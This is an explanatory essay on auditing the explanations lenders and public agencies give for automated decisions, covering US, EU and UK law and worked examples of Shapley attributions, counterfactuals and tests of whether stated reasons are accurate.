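# Auditing the Explanations Given for Automated Decisions About People

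## Automated decisions and the explanations that the law requires

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, a decision about a person. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and public agencies use them to decide on benefits. Some systems are fixed tables of points that a clerk could work through by hand, while others are machine-learning models that derive their rules from records of past cases. In many situations, American, European and British law requires the organization responsible for a decision to tell the person something about how it was made. Auditing such an explanation means checking, from outside the organization, whether it is true and whether it leaves out anything that affected the decision.

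The operator is the body that uses the system to make decisions and owes the explanation, such as a lender or a benefits agency. The affected person is the person the decision is about. An auditor is anyone independent of the operator who tests the operator's claims, including regulators, court experts, public audit offices, researchers and journalists. The stated explanation is the operator's account of why a decision came out as it did.

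### From application to notice

A woman applying for a car loan enters her job, her income and the age of the car on a form, and the lender buys her credit report from a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of how people have borrowed and repaid. The lender's system turns these data into a score. *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK* (Lui, Lamb and Durodola, 2025) explains that in the linear models banks use, each variable has a weight that reflects the record of past applicants. The bank accepts applicants who score above a threshold it sets and rejects those who score below it. For the American scoring company Fair Isaac, the paper gives weights of 35% for repayment history, 30% for amounts owed, 15% for the length of the credit history, and 10% each for new credit and the mix of credit types. Neural networks pass their inputs through several layers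 of calculation and have no such short list of weights to read, which is the main reason scholars call them opaque.

Suppose the lender accepts anyone who scores 620 points or more, and the applicant scores 590. The lender refuses her. If it is American, it must give her its reasons in an adverse action notice, which US law requires when a lender refuses credit or worsens its terms. A further calculation produces those reasons, and it can go wrong even when the score is right. The reasons can also accurately explain a score based on bad data, such as another person's missed payments in her credit report. The decision is then wrong, but the accurate explanation gives her a chance to notice the error.

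### Forms of explanation

The lender could explain this refusal in several ways. The most common in American lending is a list of principal reasons, the factors that the lender must name as the main causes of the refusal. Lenders often choose these from a numbered list of reason codes. Her list might give "late payments" and "age of automobile", with no figures.

A feature attribution gives each input a share of the difference between her score and a reference score. If the reference is 660, the average among accepted applicants, the attribution must account for a gap of 70 points. With invented figures, it could assign minus 45 to late payments, minus 20 to card balances, minus 15 to the age of the car, and plus 10 to years in her present job.

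A counterfactual explanation gives the changes to the inputs that would have changed the decision. If the score is a simple sum of points, a payment record like the reference group's would have raised the applicant's score to 635 and got her the loan. Lower card balances and a newer car would together have raised it to 625, which was also enough. Lower balances alone would have left her short at 610, as would a newer car alone at 605.

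Finally, the lender might describe the system in general terms, saying that it scores applicants on their payment record, debts, car and employment, and refuses anyone who scores below 620. Every applicant gets the same text. Fair Isaac's percentages are information of this kind. She can learn from them that repayment history generally has the most weight, but not whether her own repayment history led to her refusal.

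### Accuracy, completeness and intelligibility

An operator that explains a decision in any of these forms is making a claim about its system, and the claim can fail in different ways. An explanation is accurate if it matches what the system did, a property researchers call faithfulness or fidelity. If the lender writes "insufficient income" when income made no difference to the applicant's score, the explanation is inaccurate, even if it sounds plausible to her or to the clerk who sends it.

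An explanation is complete if it omits no factor or step that mattered to the decision. A notice that gives only her late payments is accurate but incomplete, because it leaves out the car. The counterfactual about her payment record is also true but incomplete. The omission is more awkward here because she cannot undo a late payment, and the lender has not mentioned the lower balances and the newer car that would also have got her the loan.

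An explanation is intelligible if the affected person can understand it and use it. The full table of points might be accurate and complete but useless to most applicants. An auditor has to study the people who read an explanation to test whether it is intelligible, but has to compare it with the system itself to test whether it is accurate and complete. Success in one study is no evidence of success in the other, because a false reason can be clear. The legal duties differ considerably in which of these qualities they secure.

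### The United States: specific reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race, sex or age, and it entitles a refused applicant to a written statement of specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. A lender must also give reasons when it closes an account, makes its terms less favorable or declines to raise a credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer finance, brought together the rules on giving reasons in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which is quoted below.

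A lender's notice must be specific and name the "principal reason(s)" for its decision. The lender cannot meet this standard by citing its internal policies or by saying that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score, so "590 points, 620 needed" would not be enough for the car loan, though true. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders often use a sample form with a checklist of reasons, and if the real reason is not on the form, ticking the closest one is a breach.

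For credit scoring systems, the interpretations also require the lender to give only factors that the system scored, and to include every factor that was a principal reason. The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the interpretations give "age of automobile" as an example. But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

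The US rules require explanations to be accurate. They require completeness only for the principal reasons, and little for intelligibility beyond specific wording. The applicant should learn that the age of her car counted against her, but she has no right under these rules to learn that it lowered her score by 15 points, or that a newer car and lower card balances would together have changed the decision.

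A refusal can also come with a second list of factors, which auditors have to keep separate from the first. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit reports, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the person is among them. The CFPB has noted that disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. A credit bureau's score takes no account of the car, so if the lender copied only the bureau's factors into its notice, the applicant would not learn of any reason related to the car.

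Congress required the notices for two purposes, which a federal appeals court identified in 1983 as consumer protection and education. Lenders who must explain a refusal find it harder to discriminate, and applicants who know the reason can improve their standing or correct a mistake in the data. An inaccurate reason defeats both purposes. If an applicant is refused because of an error in her credit report but the notice says "insufficient income", she may look for a better-paid job and leave the error uncorrected.

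The 2022 circular dealt with lenders who use models so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's position was that the duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies whatever the technology. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving such reasons, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. The most useful passage for auditors is in a footnote about post-hoc explanation methods, which many lenders run on a finished model to estimate which inputs drove its output. The CFPB wrote that these methods approximate the model and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations", which may be impossible with less interpretable models. Even a lender using a well-known software package therefore needed separate evidence that the factors it named had driven the decision.

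A further circular, numbered 2023-03, concerned the proper use of the sample forms. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. Withdrawing a circular does not repeal the statute or the regulation that it interprets. The duty to give specific reasons never came from the circulars, and the sentence about factors "actually considered or scored" is in the official interpretations of Regulation B. Lenders and auditors did lose an express official statement that complexity is no excuse and that approximations need validation. In my view, the need for validation still follows inescapably from the rule on accuracy for any lender that relies on an approximation, since a lender that cannot check its approximation cannot know whether its notices are lawful. But an auditor now has to argue for validation from that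 rule, whereas in 2023 they could simply cite a circular.

### The European Union: the logic of a decision and its main elements

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both lenders and public agencies. Its Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the GDPR's recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an operator may take such decisions only if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. An operator that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

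The duty to explain is in Article 15(1)(h), part of the right of access to one's own data. It entitles people, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Scholars argued for years over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in Recital 71, which is not binding, but not in Article 22. Lui and colleagues describe the two camps. Wachter and colleagues held that the GDPR requires only an account in advance of how the system functions, the general description in the list of forms above. Casey, Farhangi and Vogl found a right to explanation in Article 22, and a stronger one when that article is read with the GDPR's rules on data protection by design. The Court of Justice of the EU has since moved away from the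 narrow reading, holding in its Dun & Bradstreet judgment of February 2025 that operators must explain the procedure and principles actually applied.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", so a decision still falls under the article if an employee simply approves every score. The Court widened the article's scope in its December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that where a lender "draws strongly" on a bureau's score, producing the score can itself be an automated decision. The woman with the car loan might then be able to question both the lender and the bureau, and an auditor might need to examine both of their systems.

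The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital legislation, but they are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the Parliament were to follow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). In mid-November, Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026) still described the changes as planned. Someone refused credit in early December 2026 therefore relies on the existing text of Articles 15 and 22.

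Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, also gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (quoted from the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page). The deployer, the Act's term for the body that uses the system, must provide them. The right applies only when the system is a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which includes credit assessment, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

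Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research consortium, published an argument that the GDPR may therefore limit the article's practical effect. The argument is persuasive for fully automated refusals, but less so where an official or a loan officer makes the final decision, because Article 86 requires only that the decision be based on the system's output. Human involvement also does not remove a system from the high-risk list, according to the draft Commission guidelines summarised in *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026). The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, wants explanations to be good enough for people to challenge a decision effectively (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026). Article 86's "main elements" standard is looser than that, and looser than the American ban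 on omitting a principal reason.

It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and that summer's amendments, in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), neither change Article 86 nor explicitly postpone it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. But the amendments postpone the high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, including the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, and Article 86 cannot apply without a high-risk system.

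For high-risk systems already in use before the high-risk rules begin to apply, the Act's transitional rule binds operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. On the plain wording, a private lender that puts a scoring model into service in 2026 and leaves its design alone could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. An auditor checking such a lender today can rely more safely on the GDPR.

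### The United Kingdom: safeguards for decisions without meaningful human involvement

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. The new articles generally permit significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards, but keep tighter limits for sensitive categories of data such as health. Article 22C contains the safeguards. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), they include the rights to receive information about the decision, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

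A right to information about a decision may not include a right to the reasons for it. Huq's list does not include a right to the criteria and weightings a bank uses. Before the change, Lui and colleagues had argued for a statutory right that would include them, and they reported surveys in which the public wanted one.

The safeguards also do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where an AI system materially influenced the result. Article 22C does not apply if a loan officer looks at the 590 points, considers the file and signs the refusal, but it does apply if the officer signs whatever the screen shows. The operator's claim that a person made the decision is therefore worth auditing, and records of how long officers spend on a file and how often they depart from the score would be relevant evidence.

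Huq looks to an older rule to fill part of the gap for public bodies. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, about a minister who overrode a local council's plans for its schools, Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had taken reasonable steps to obtain the information he needed. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation must likewise inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable. He acknowledges that courts intervene only where no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that such a lenient test is enough and suggests closer review where AI puts fundamental rights at risk. Even on Craig's stricter view, the duty concerns what the authority found out before it decided. A benefits claimant who won on this ground would have shown that the official knew too little about the system, but might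 still not know why the system scored the claim as it did.

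## How a score is turned into stated reasons

To find the reasons for a refusal, the lender picks a reference applicant, compares the refused applicant's score with theirs, and divides the gap among the inputs. It then groups the inputs under reason codes, ranks the groups, cuts the list to a few entries and puts each entry into words. The lender has a choice at most of these steps, and the law settles few of those choices.

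A model with three yes-or-no inputs is small enough to work through by hand. U is 1 if the applicant uses little of the limit on her credit cards, H is 1 if she has a long credit history, and D is 1 if she has no recent missed payment. With invented weights,

Score = 560 + 40U + 20H + 40D + 30UH

and the lender approves anyone who scores 640 or more. The last term adds 30 points only when low card use and a long history occur together. The applicant here uses her cards heavily and has a short history, but has not missed a payment recently. Her profile is (0, 0, 1), she scores 600, and the lender refuses her.

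### Dividing the gap between two scores

Suppose the lender compares her with the best possible applicant, (1, 1, 1), who scores 690. The payment record is the same in both profiles, so card use and credit history account for the whole 90-point gap. Each factor's share depends on which one changes first. Lowering her card use first raises the score from 600 to 640, and lengthening her history then raises it to 690, so card use accounts for 40 points and history for 50. In the other order, history accounts for 20 points and card use for 70.

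Neither order has a better claim than the other, so the usual solution is to average them. That gives card use 55 points, the mean of 40 and 70, and history 35, the mean of 50 and 20. These averages are Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. For n inputs, the share of input k is

$$\phi_k=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{k\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{k\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

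N is the set of all inputs, and S is any group of them that leaves out k. The term v(S) is the score of a hybrid applicant with the reference's values for the inputs in S and the real applicant's values for the rest. For each S, the formula calculates how many points changing k adds after the inputs in S have changed, and weights the result by the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before k. The inputs' shares always add up to the gap.

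Nair, Feng and colleagues proposed this method for refusal notices while working at the bank Wells Fargo, in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). If a model simply adds up its inputs, each input's share is its weight times the difference between the two applicants on that input, and no averaging is needed. If the model also has joint terms, the averaging splits each one equally between the inputs involved. Here, card use gets 15 of the 30 joint points on top of its own 40, and history gets the other 15 on top of its own 20. The calculation needs the score of every hybrid, so each added input doubles the work, but Nair and colleagues consider it manageable for up to about twenty inputs.

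### Choosing the reference

They report that lenders commonly give the reference applicant the best or nearly the best value on every input. But the refused applicant did not need 690 points to be approved. If the lender compares her with (1, 0, 1), who scores exactly 640, card use accounts for all 40 missing points and history no longer appears in the explanation. History returns if the lender instead compares her with (1, 1, 0), another profile near the approval line, which scores 650 despite a recent missed payment.

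| Reference (U, H, D) | Reference's score | Gap | Card use | Credit history | Payment record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 690 | 90 | 55 | 35 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 1) | 640 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 650 | 50 | 55 | 35 | −40 |

The applicant and the model are the same in all three rows. The minus sign means her payment record is better than the reference's, so card use alone can account for more than the whole gap.

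Regulation B does not require a particular method. Its official interpretations give two examples, quoted in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019). One identifies the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The other uses the average of all applicants. Comparing an applicant with everyone can fail to explain a refusal. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) gives the example of Ruth, whose predicted chance of success was 0.73, just too low for approval but above the average of 0.70 in the data. Shapley shares measured from that average explain why she scored slightly above it, but she wanted to know why she did not get the loan.

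*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the approval line, because a notice should show the applicant where she fell short of qualifying. The reference applicant in the illustration by Nair and colleagues is far from that line, with a 1.6% predicted chance of default when the cutoff was 25%. The argument seems right, but it doesn't settle which reference to use, because the last two rows of the table both use references close to the line and still give different reasons.

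Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group affects the stated reasons in simulated credit data. They compared each refused applicant first with 50 random applicants from just inside the approval line, then with the 50 from the same band whom the model treated as most similar to the refused applicant. Switching between these groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which is known only in a simulation, changed it for about 7%, so the choice of comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

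In the most extreme case, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her card limits. When she was compared with the random group, late payments were the main reason for refusal and card use counted slightly in her favor. When she was compared with the similar group, all of whom had also paid late, card use was the main reason. A real lender's figure could be well above or below 32%. But a lender could have defended using either group under the first of Regulation B's example methods, because both consisted of applicants at or just above the passing score.

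### From shares to wording

Lenders often hold several versions of the same fact, such as three counts of late payments, and the shares of these inputs must be combined under one reason code. For one simulated applicant, Nair and colleagues calculated shares of 31% for the number of accounts 30 days late, 29% for the amount past due and 27% for the age of her oldest credit account. A notice with room for two reasons would have listed late payment twice and left out credit age. After the researchers merged their ten inputs into five groups, late payment had a share of 76% and credit age 30%, with small negative shares bringing the total to 100%. The same notice would then have listed both reasons.

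The lender should merge the inputs before dividing the gap because, as Sudjianto and Burakov warn, the shares of single inputs do not generally add up to the share of the group. They do in the three-input example, where no more than two inputs act jointly. However, merging loses detail. A large share for "revolving credit" does not show whether the notice should name a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them.

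Next the lender ranks the groups and keeps only the top ones, usually four. Barocas and colleagues describe that number as a custom under Regulation B, not a fixed limit. Splitting joint effects equally can push an important factor below the cutoff. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a short credit history and high card use add 4 units of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The equal split assigns 2 units each to the history and the card use, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either the history or the card use would have removed all 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the card figure was a data error, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

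A lender could instead rank each factor by how much changing it alone would change the score. But this rule fails when an applicant has two defects and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Fixing only one leaves the score unchanged, so the rule attributes none of the penalty to either defect.

Errors can also enter a notice at the last step, when it is worded. Some developers use a language model to write the explanation from the ranked factors. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system and gave the model the four main factors with their directions. In the case they audited, three of the four appeared in the text as raising the applicant's risk, although the attribution had them lowering it. An error rate can't be estimated from one case with a very small model, but the case shows that a notice can be wrong even when the shares are correct.

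Two lenders using the same model could both calculate honestly and still give the same applicant different reasons. One notice might list "level of card use" and "length of credit history", and the other only "level of card use". If an auditor recomputes the shares using a different reference from the lender's, a mismatch does not show that the notice is wrong. To judge whether a notice is accurate, the auditor first has to know the lender's reference, grouping and ranking rule, including where the list stops.

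### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing the gap at all. The lender searches for the closest profile that the system would approve:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\ge t$$

Here x is the applicant's profile, x′ an altered profile, f the score, t the approval threshold and d a measure of distance. Lower card use alone would raise the applicant's score to 640, which is enough for approval, while a longer history alone would raise it only to 620. Both changes would raise it to 690, but that is more change than she needs. If distance is the number of changed inputs, the answer is "lower your card use". This answer matches the attribution against (1, 0, 1) because that reference is the closest approved profile.

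When the inputs are in dollars, years and percentages, which counterfactual is closest depends heavily on how distance is measured. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggest dividing each change by the input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the input typically varies, and adding up the results. A given change then counts for less in an input that varies widely. The scaling fails for a yes-or-no input when more than half of the applicants share an answer, because the median absolute deviation is then zero. Their search penalizes missing the target score instead of strictly requiring the target to be met, and they raise the penalty until the result is close enough.

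They present this distance as an initial choice to refine for each task, and recommend giving people several counterfactuals. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a made-up loan case in which one counterfactual is smallest by the number of inputs changed and another is smallest by a scaled distance, so the lender can choose between them.

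### How much explanation methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) ran six attribution methods on the same models. Two of them, SHAP and LIME, are common in credit. SHAP is a family of Shapley calculations that usually takes a sample of background records as its reference. LIME scores altered versions of the applicant's record, fits a simple linear model to those scores and reports that model's weights. The other four methods use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input.

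For a neural network trained on the records of American criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the inputs in opposite directions for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a public set of 1,000 loan applicants, possibly because it has twenty inputs and the defendant data has only seven. Some of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a Shapley share describes the effect of switching to another profile, so two conflicting rankings can both be right about the model.

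People who use these methods have little guidance when the methods conflict. The researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met such disagreements. In a separate study, 14 people who had met them at work described how they resolved them. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring which explanation fitted the model better. The paper's figure of 86% for arbitrary methods or none therefore represents 12 of 14 people. Participants also often preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which is more troubling for notices because it favors plausible reasons over accurate ones.

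Pratama and Tseng compared SHAP and LIME on a model trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their top ten inputs, but the order agreed only weakly (rank correlation 0.43, not statistically significant). The overlap is also weak evidence of agreement, because the model had only 17 inputs and two random lists of ten would share about six.

A single method can also give different answers on different runs, because many SHAP programs estimate the shares by sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports repeated runs for the same model and people. With plain random sampling and one type of neural network, in 28% of comparisons on German Credit and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, both credit datasets, the top three inputs differed by more than a baseline drawn from randomized explanations. The shares hardly changed. When several inputs have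 almost equal shares, a tiny change decides which of them are in the top three, though the leading reason can stay the same.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) also found that the strongest and weakest variables kept their ranks across different models of Taiwanese credit card defaults, while others changed rank. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports more reassuring results. Sorting an input such as age into bands changed the size of its SHAP share but left the ranking almost unchanged.

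An auditor should expect the third and fourth reasons in a notice to be less reliable than the first. Lenders can remove the sampling noise by calculating the shares exactly. With six groups of inputs, Sudjianto and Burakov needed only 64 scores per reference to do this.

### The assumptions behind a short list of reasons

A correctly calculated reason may still be of little use to the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals both include only a few inputs, and that their usefulness depends on four assumptions that lenders rarely justify.

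The first is that a change in an input corresponds to something a person can do. To follow the advice "Lower your card use", the applicant might pay down her card with money from a skipped loan payment. Her profile would then be (1, 0, 0), and she would score 600 again. The notice did not mention her payment record, because it had not counted against her, so she had no warning to protect it. In the paper's example, someone takes a better-paid job to raise his income, which shortens his length of employment, another input to the model.

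The second assumption is that lenders can put inputs on a common scale using only the variation in their own data. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income on one lender's scale and $10,000 on another's, so the two could explain the same refusal differently, and neither scale reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. The third assumption is that the credit decision is separate from the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance will not stay in the old one to lengthen an employment record.

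Finally, lenders assume that the model is stable, but they retrain their models. They assume that moving an input in the recommended direction always helps, but a model might favor people with two to four years in a job over people with five. They also assume that the outcome is a simple yes or no, but advice on how to get a loan at a high interest rate may be useless to someone who wants a low one. According to the same paper, Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honor even if the model has since changed.

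Principal reasons should identify what weighed most against the applicant, including things she cannot change, whereas counterfactuals usually identify the easiest change that would get her approved. Counterfactual advice about card use could hide that the decision depended largely on something she cannot change, such as race. A lender that chooses what to disclose can choose in its own interest. It could tailor the advice to her circumstances only by collecting more data about her life.

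Barocas and colleagues rely on reasoning and hypothetical cases, and do not measure how often real notices mislead people. Most of their objections concern usefulness, but their objection about scaling also concerns accuracy, because the scale can determine which inputs rank first.

### Models simple enough to read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose position Pratama and Tseng summarize, argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable by construction, rather than complicated models explained after the fact. The three-input example supports her. The points table 560 + 50U + 30H + 30D has no joint term, yet with a cutoff of 640 it gives the same decisions as the original model for all eight possible profiles. Under this table, the applicant scores 590. Compared with (1, 1, 1), she loses 50 points on card use and 30 on history, regardless of which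 input is changed first, and anyone with the table can check this.

The lender still has to choose a reference, and the two officially suggested methods under Regulation B can rank the reasons in opposite orders, even for a model this simple. Suppose 30% of all applicants have low card use and 90% have a long history. The average applicant then gets 15 points for card use and 27 for history, so history is the main reason under the method that compares her with all applicants. Everyone at or above the approval line gets the full 50 points for low card use and at most 30 for history, so card use is the main reason under the other method.

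Simple tables can also be less accurate. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that a traditional scorecard gives card use of 85% the same value in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments. How much accuracy this loses depends on the data. Pratama and Tseng describe the advantage of tree-based models over simple regression in credit benchmarks as material but not overwhelming, and lenders are reluctant to give it up.

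Nair and colleagues object to tables that sort inputs into bands, because two almost identical applicants on either side of a band's edge can get different decisions that nobody could justify to them. They recommend constraining a more flexible model so that, for example, additional late payments can never improve a score. In their simulated data, the constraint did not reduce accuracy on new cases. The constrained neural network ranked the defaulter as riskier in 79.7% of pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, compared with 78.7% for the unconstrained network.

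## Testing whether a stated reason is accurate

Suppose the applicant from the three-input example receives a notice that gives "recent missed payment" as the reason for her refusal. She uses her cards heavily and has a short credit history, but she has not missed a payment. She scored 600, and approval requires 640. An auditor can reject this notice without running the system. The record that the system scored has D = 1, the best possible value, so her payment record cannot have lowered her score. If the lender had wrongly recorded a missed payment, D would have been 0, and the notice could have accurately explained a mistaken decision.

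Most false reasons are harder to catch because the factor they name is in the person's record and is unfavorable. The auditor then has to find out whether and how the system used that factor.

### Changing the named factor and rescoring

The simplest test is to give the named factor a more favorable value, leave the rest of the record as the system received it, and score it again to see whether the score or the decision changes. For this applicant, lower card use alone is enough for approval, while a longer history alone adds 20 points but she is still refused. "Short history" is therefore accurate if a reason only has to have lowered her score, but not if changing it alone has to reverse the decision. The looser standard suits American notices better, since they list several reasons and none has to be decisive alone.

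A complicated model's score changes slightly when almost any input changes, so the auditor also needs a benchmark. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the American research organization FinRegLab, provides one for credit. FinRegLab built models to predict default from credit bureau data, the complex ones using 652 inputs. It then sampled 3,000 applicants whose predicted chance of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Commercial and open-source explanation tools identified four inputs as the drivers of each refusal. The researchers moved those four inputs in a favorable direction and compared the effect with that of moving four random inputs.

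On the complex models, the tools that listed the inputs with the largest adverse SHAP shares did best. Changing the four inputs they listed lowered the predicted chance of default by 4 percentage points on average and got 13% of the refused applicants approved. Changing random inputs had no average effect and got 2% approved. Changing the inputs listed by the LIME tools raised the predicted chance of default by 1 point on average instead of lowering it. Tools that ranked SHAP shares by size regardless of sign also did worse, as one would expect, because a large share can belong to a factor that helped the applicant.

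These results also show how the test can mislead. Changing even the best tool's four inputs reversed only 15% of refusals, partly because any four inputs among hundreds carry little weight and partly because some applicants were far from approval. So if the refusal stands after the change, that is weak evidence against the stated reason. A change in the score can also be weak evidence for the stated reason if the model's scores shift a lot with small changes in the inputs. In the credit model built by Pratama and Tseng, disturbing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted chance of default by 7.8 percentage points on average, so a named factor with an effect of that size would hardly stand out.

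When an explanation gives a share to every input, the auditor can change each input in turn and compare the effects with the shares. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) scores this kind of comparison from −1 to 1. In the three-input example, the Shapley shares measured against the best applicant are 55, 35 and 0, and the effects of single changes are 40, 20 and 0. The correlation between them is 0.99, but each nonzero share is 15 points higher than the effect of changing that input alone. The score measures whether the shares follow the right pattern, so an auditor who cares about the amounts needs a stricter one.

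### Necessity and sufficiency

A factor is necessary for a decision if changing it would change the decision, and sufficient if keeping it would preserve the decision even when the other information is replaced. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, call necessity and sufficiency the building blocks of all successful explanations. To test whether the factor named in a refusal is sufficient, the auditor keeps it unchanged, gives the other factors the values of an approved applicant, and checks whether the system still refuses.

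| Test | High card use | Short history | Recent missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve this factor alone: score | rises by 40 | rises by 20 | cannot improve |
| Improve this factor alone: decision | approved (640) | refused (620) | refused (600) |
| Keep this factor, take the rest from (1, 1, 1) | refused (620) | approved (640) | approved (690) |
| Keep this factor, take the rest from (1, 1, 0) | refused (580) | refused (600) | approved (690) |

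"High card use" passes every test, and "recent missed payment" fails every test. "Short history" is not necessary for the refusal, and it is sufficient only when certain approved applicants supply the other values.

A stricter version uses many replacement values instead of one. In the definition given in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025), a set of factors S is sufficient if

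$$\Pr_{z\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\,f(z)=f(x)\;\big|\;z_S=x_S\,\bigr]\ge\delta$$

Here f is the decision, x is the applicant's record, and z is a record that shares her values on S and takes its other values from the distribution 𝒟. If all combinations of the other two inputs are equally likely, the system refuses every applicant with high card use and three in four of those with a short history. The second figure is not much higher than the refusal rate across all possible profiles, which is five in eight. Longer lists of reasons also pass more easily, and a list of every input always passes.

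Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests on language models at the bank BNY. In one task, the models matched 100 synthetic clients, each described by 18 facts, with one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, they rated 100 synthetic prompts for risk on a scale from 1 to 5. Each time, the model also named the three factors that had most influenced its answer. For each factor f, the researchers calculated

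$$PN(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[M(x_{-f}^{(t)})\ne M(x)\bigr],\qquad PS(f)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[M(x_{+f}^{(t)})=M(x)\bigr]$$

M is the model's answer, x₋f is the input with only the factor f changed, x₊f is the input with f kept and the other changeable information hidden, and n is the number of valid answers in three attempts. PN is the share of attempts in which changing f changed the answer, and PS is the share in which the answer stayed the same when the other changeable information was hidden.

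The order in which the models listed their three factors agreed only partly with either measure, necessity or sufficiency. The average rank correlation was about 0.35 for both in the advisor task, and 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency in the risk task. In 58% of the advisor answers, by either measure, some unnamed factor scored higher than the weakest of the three named, so the claim to have listed the top three was wrong. The two measures also disagreed with each other, and in the advisor task their rankings of the named factors had a correlation of 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model.

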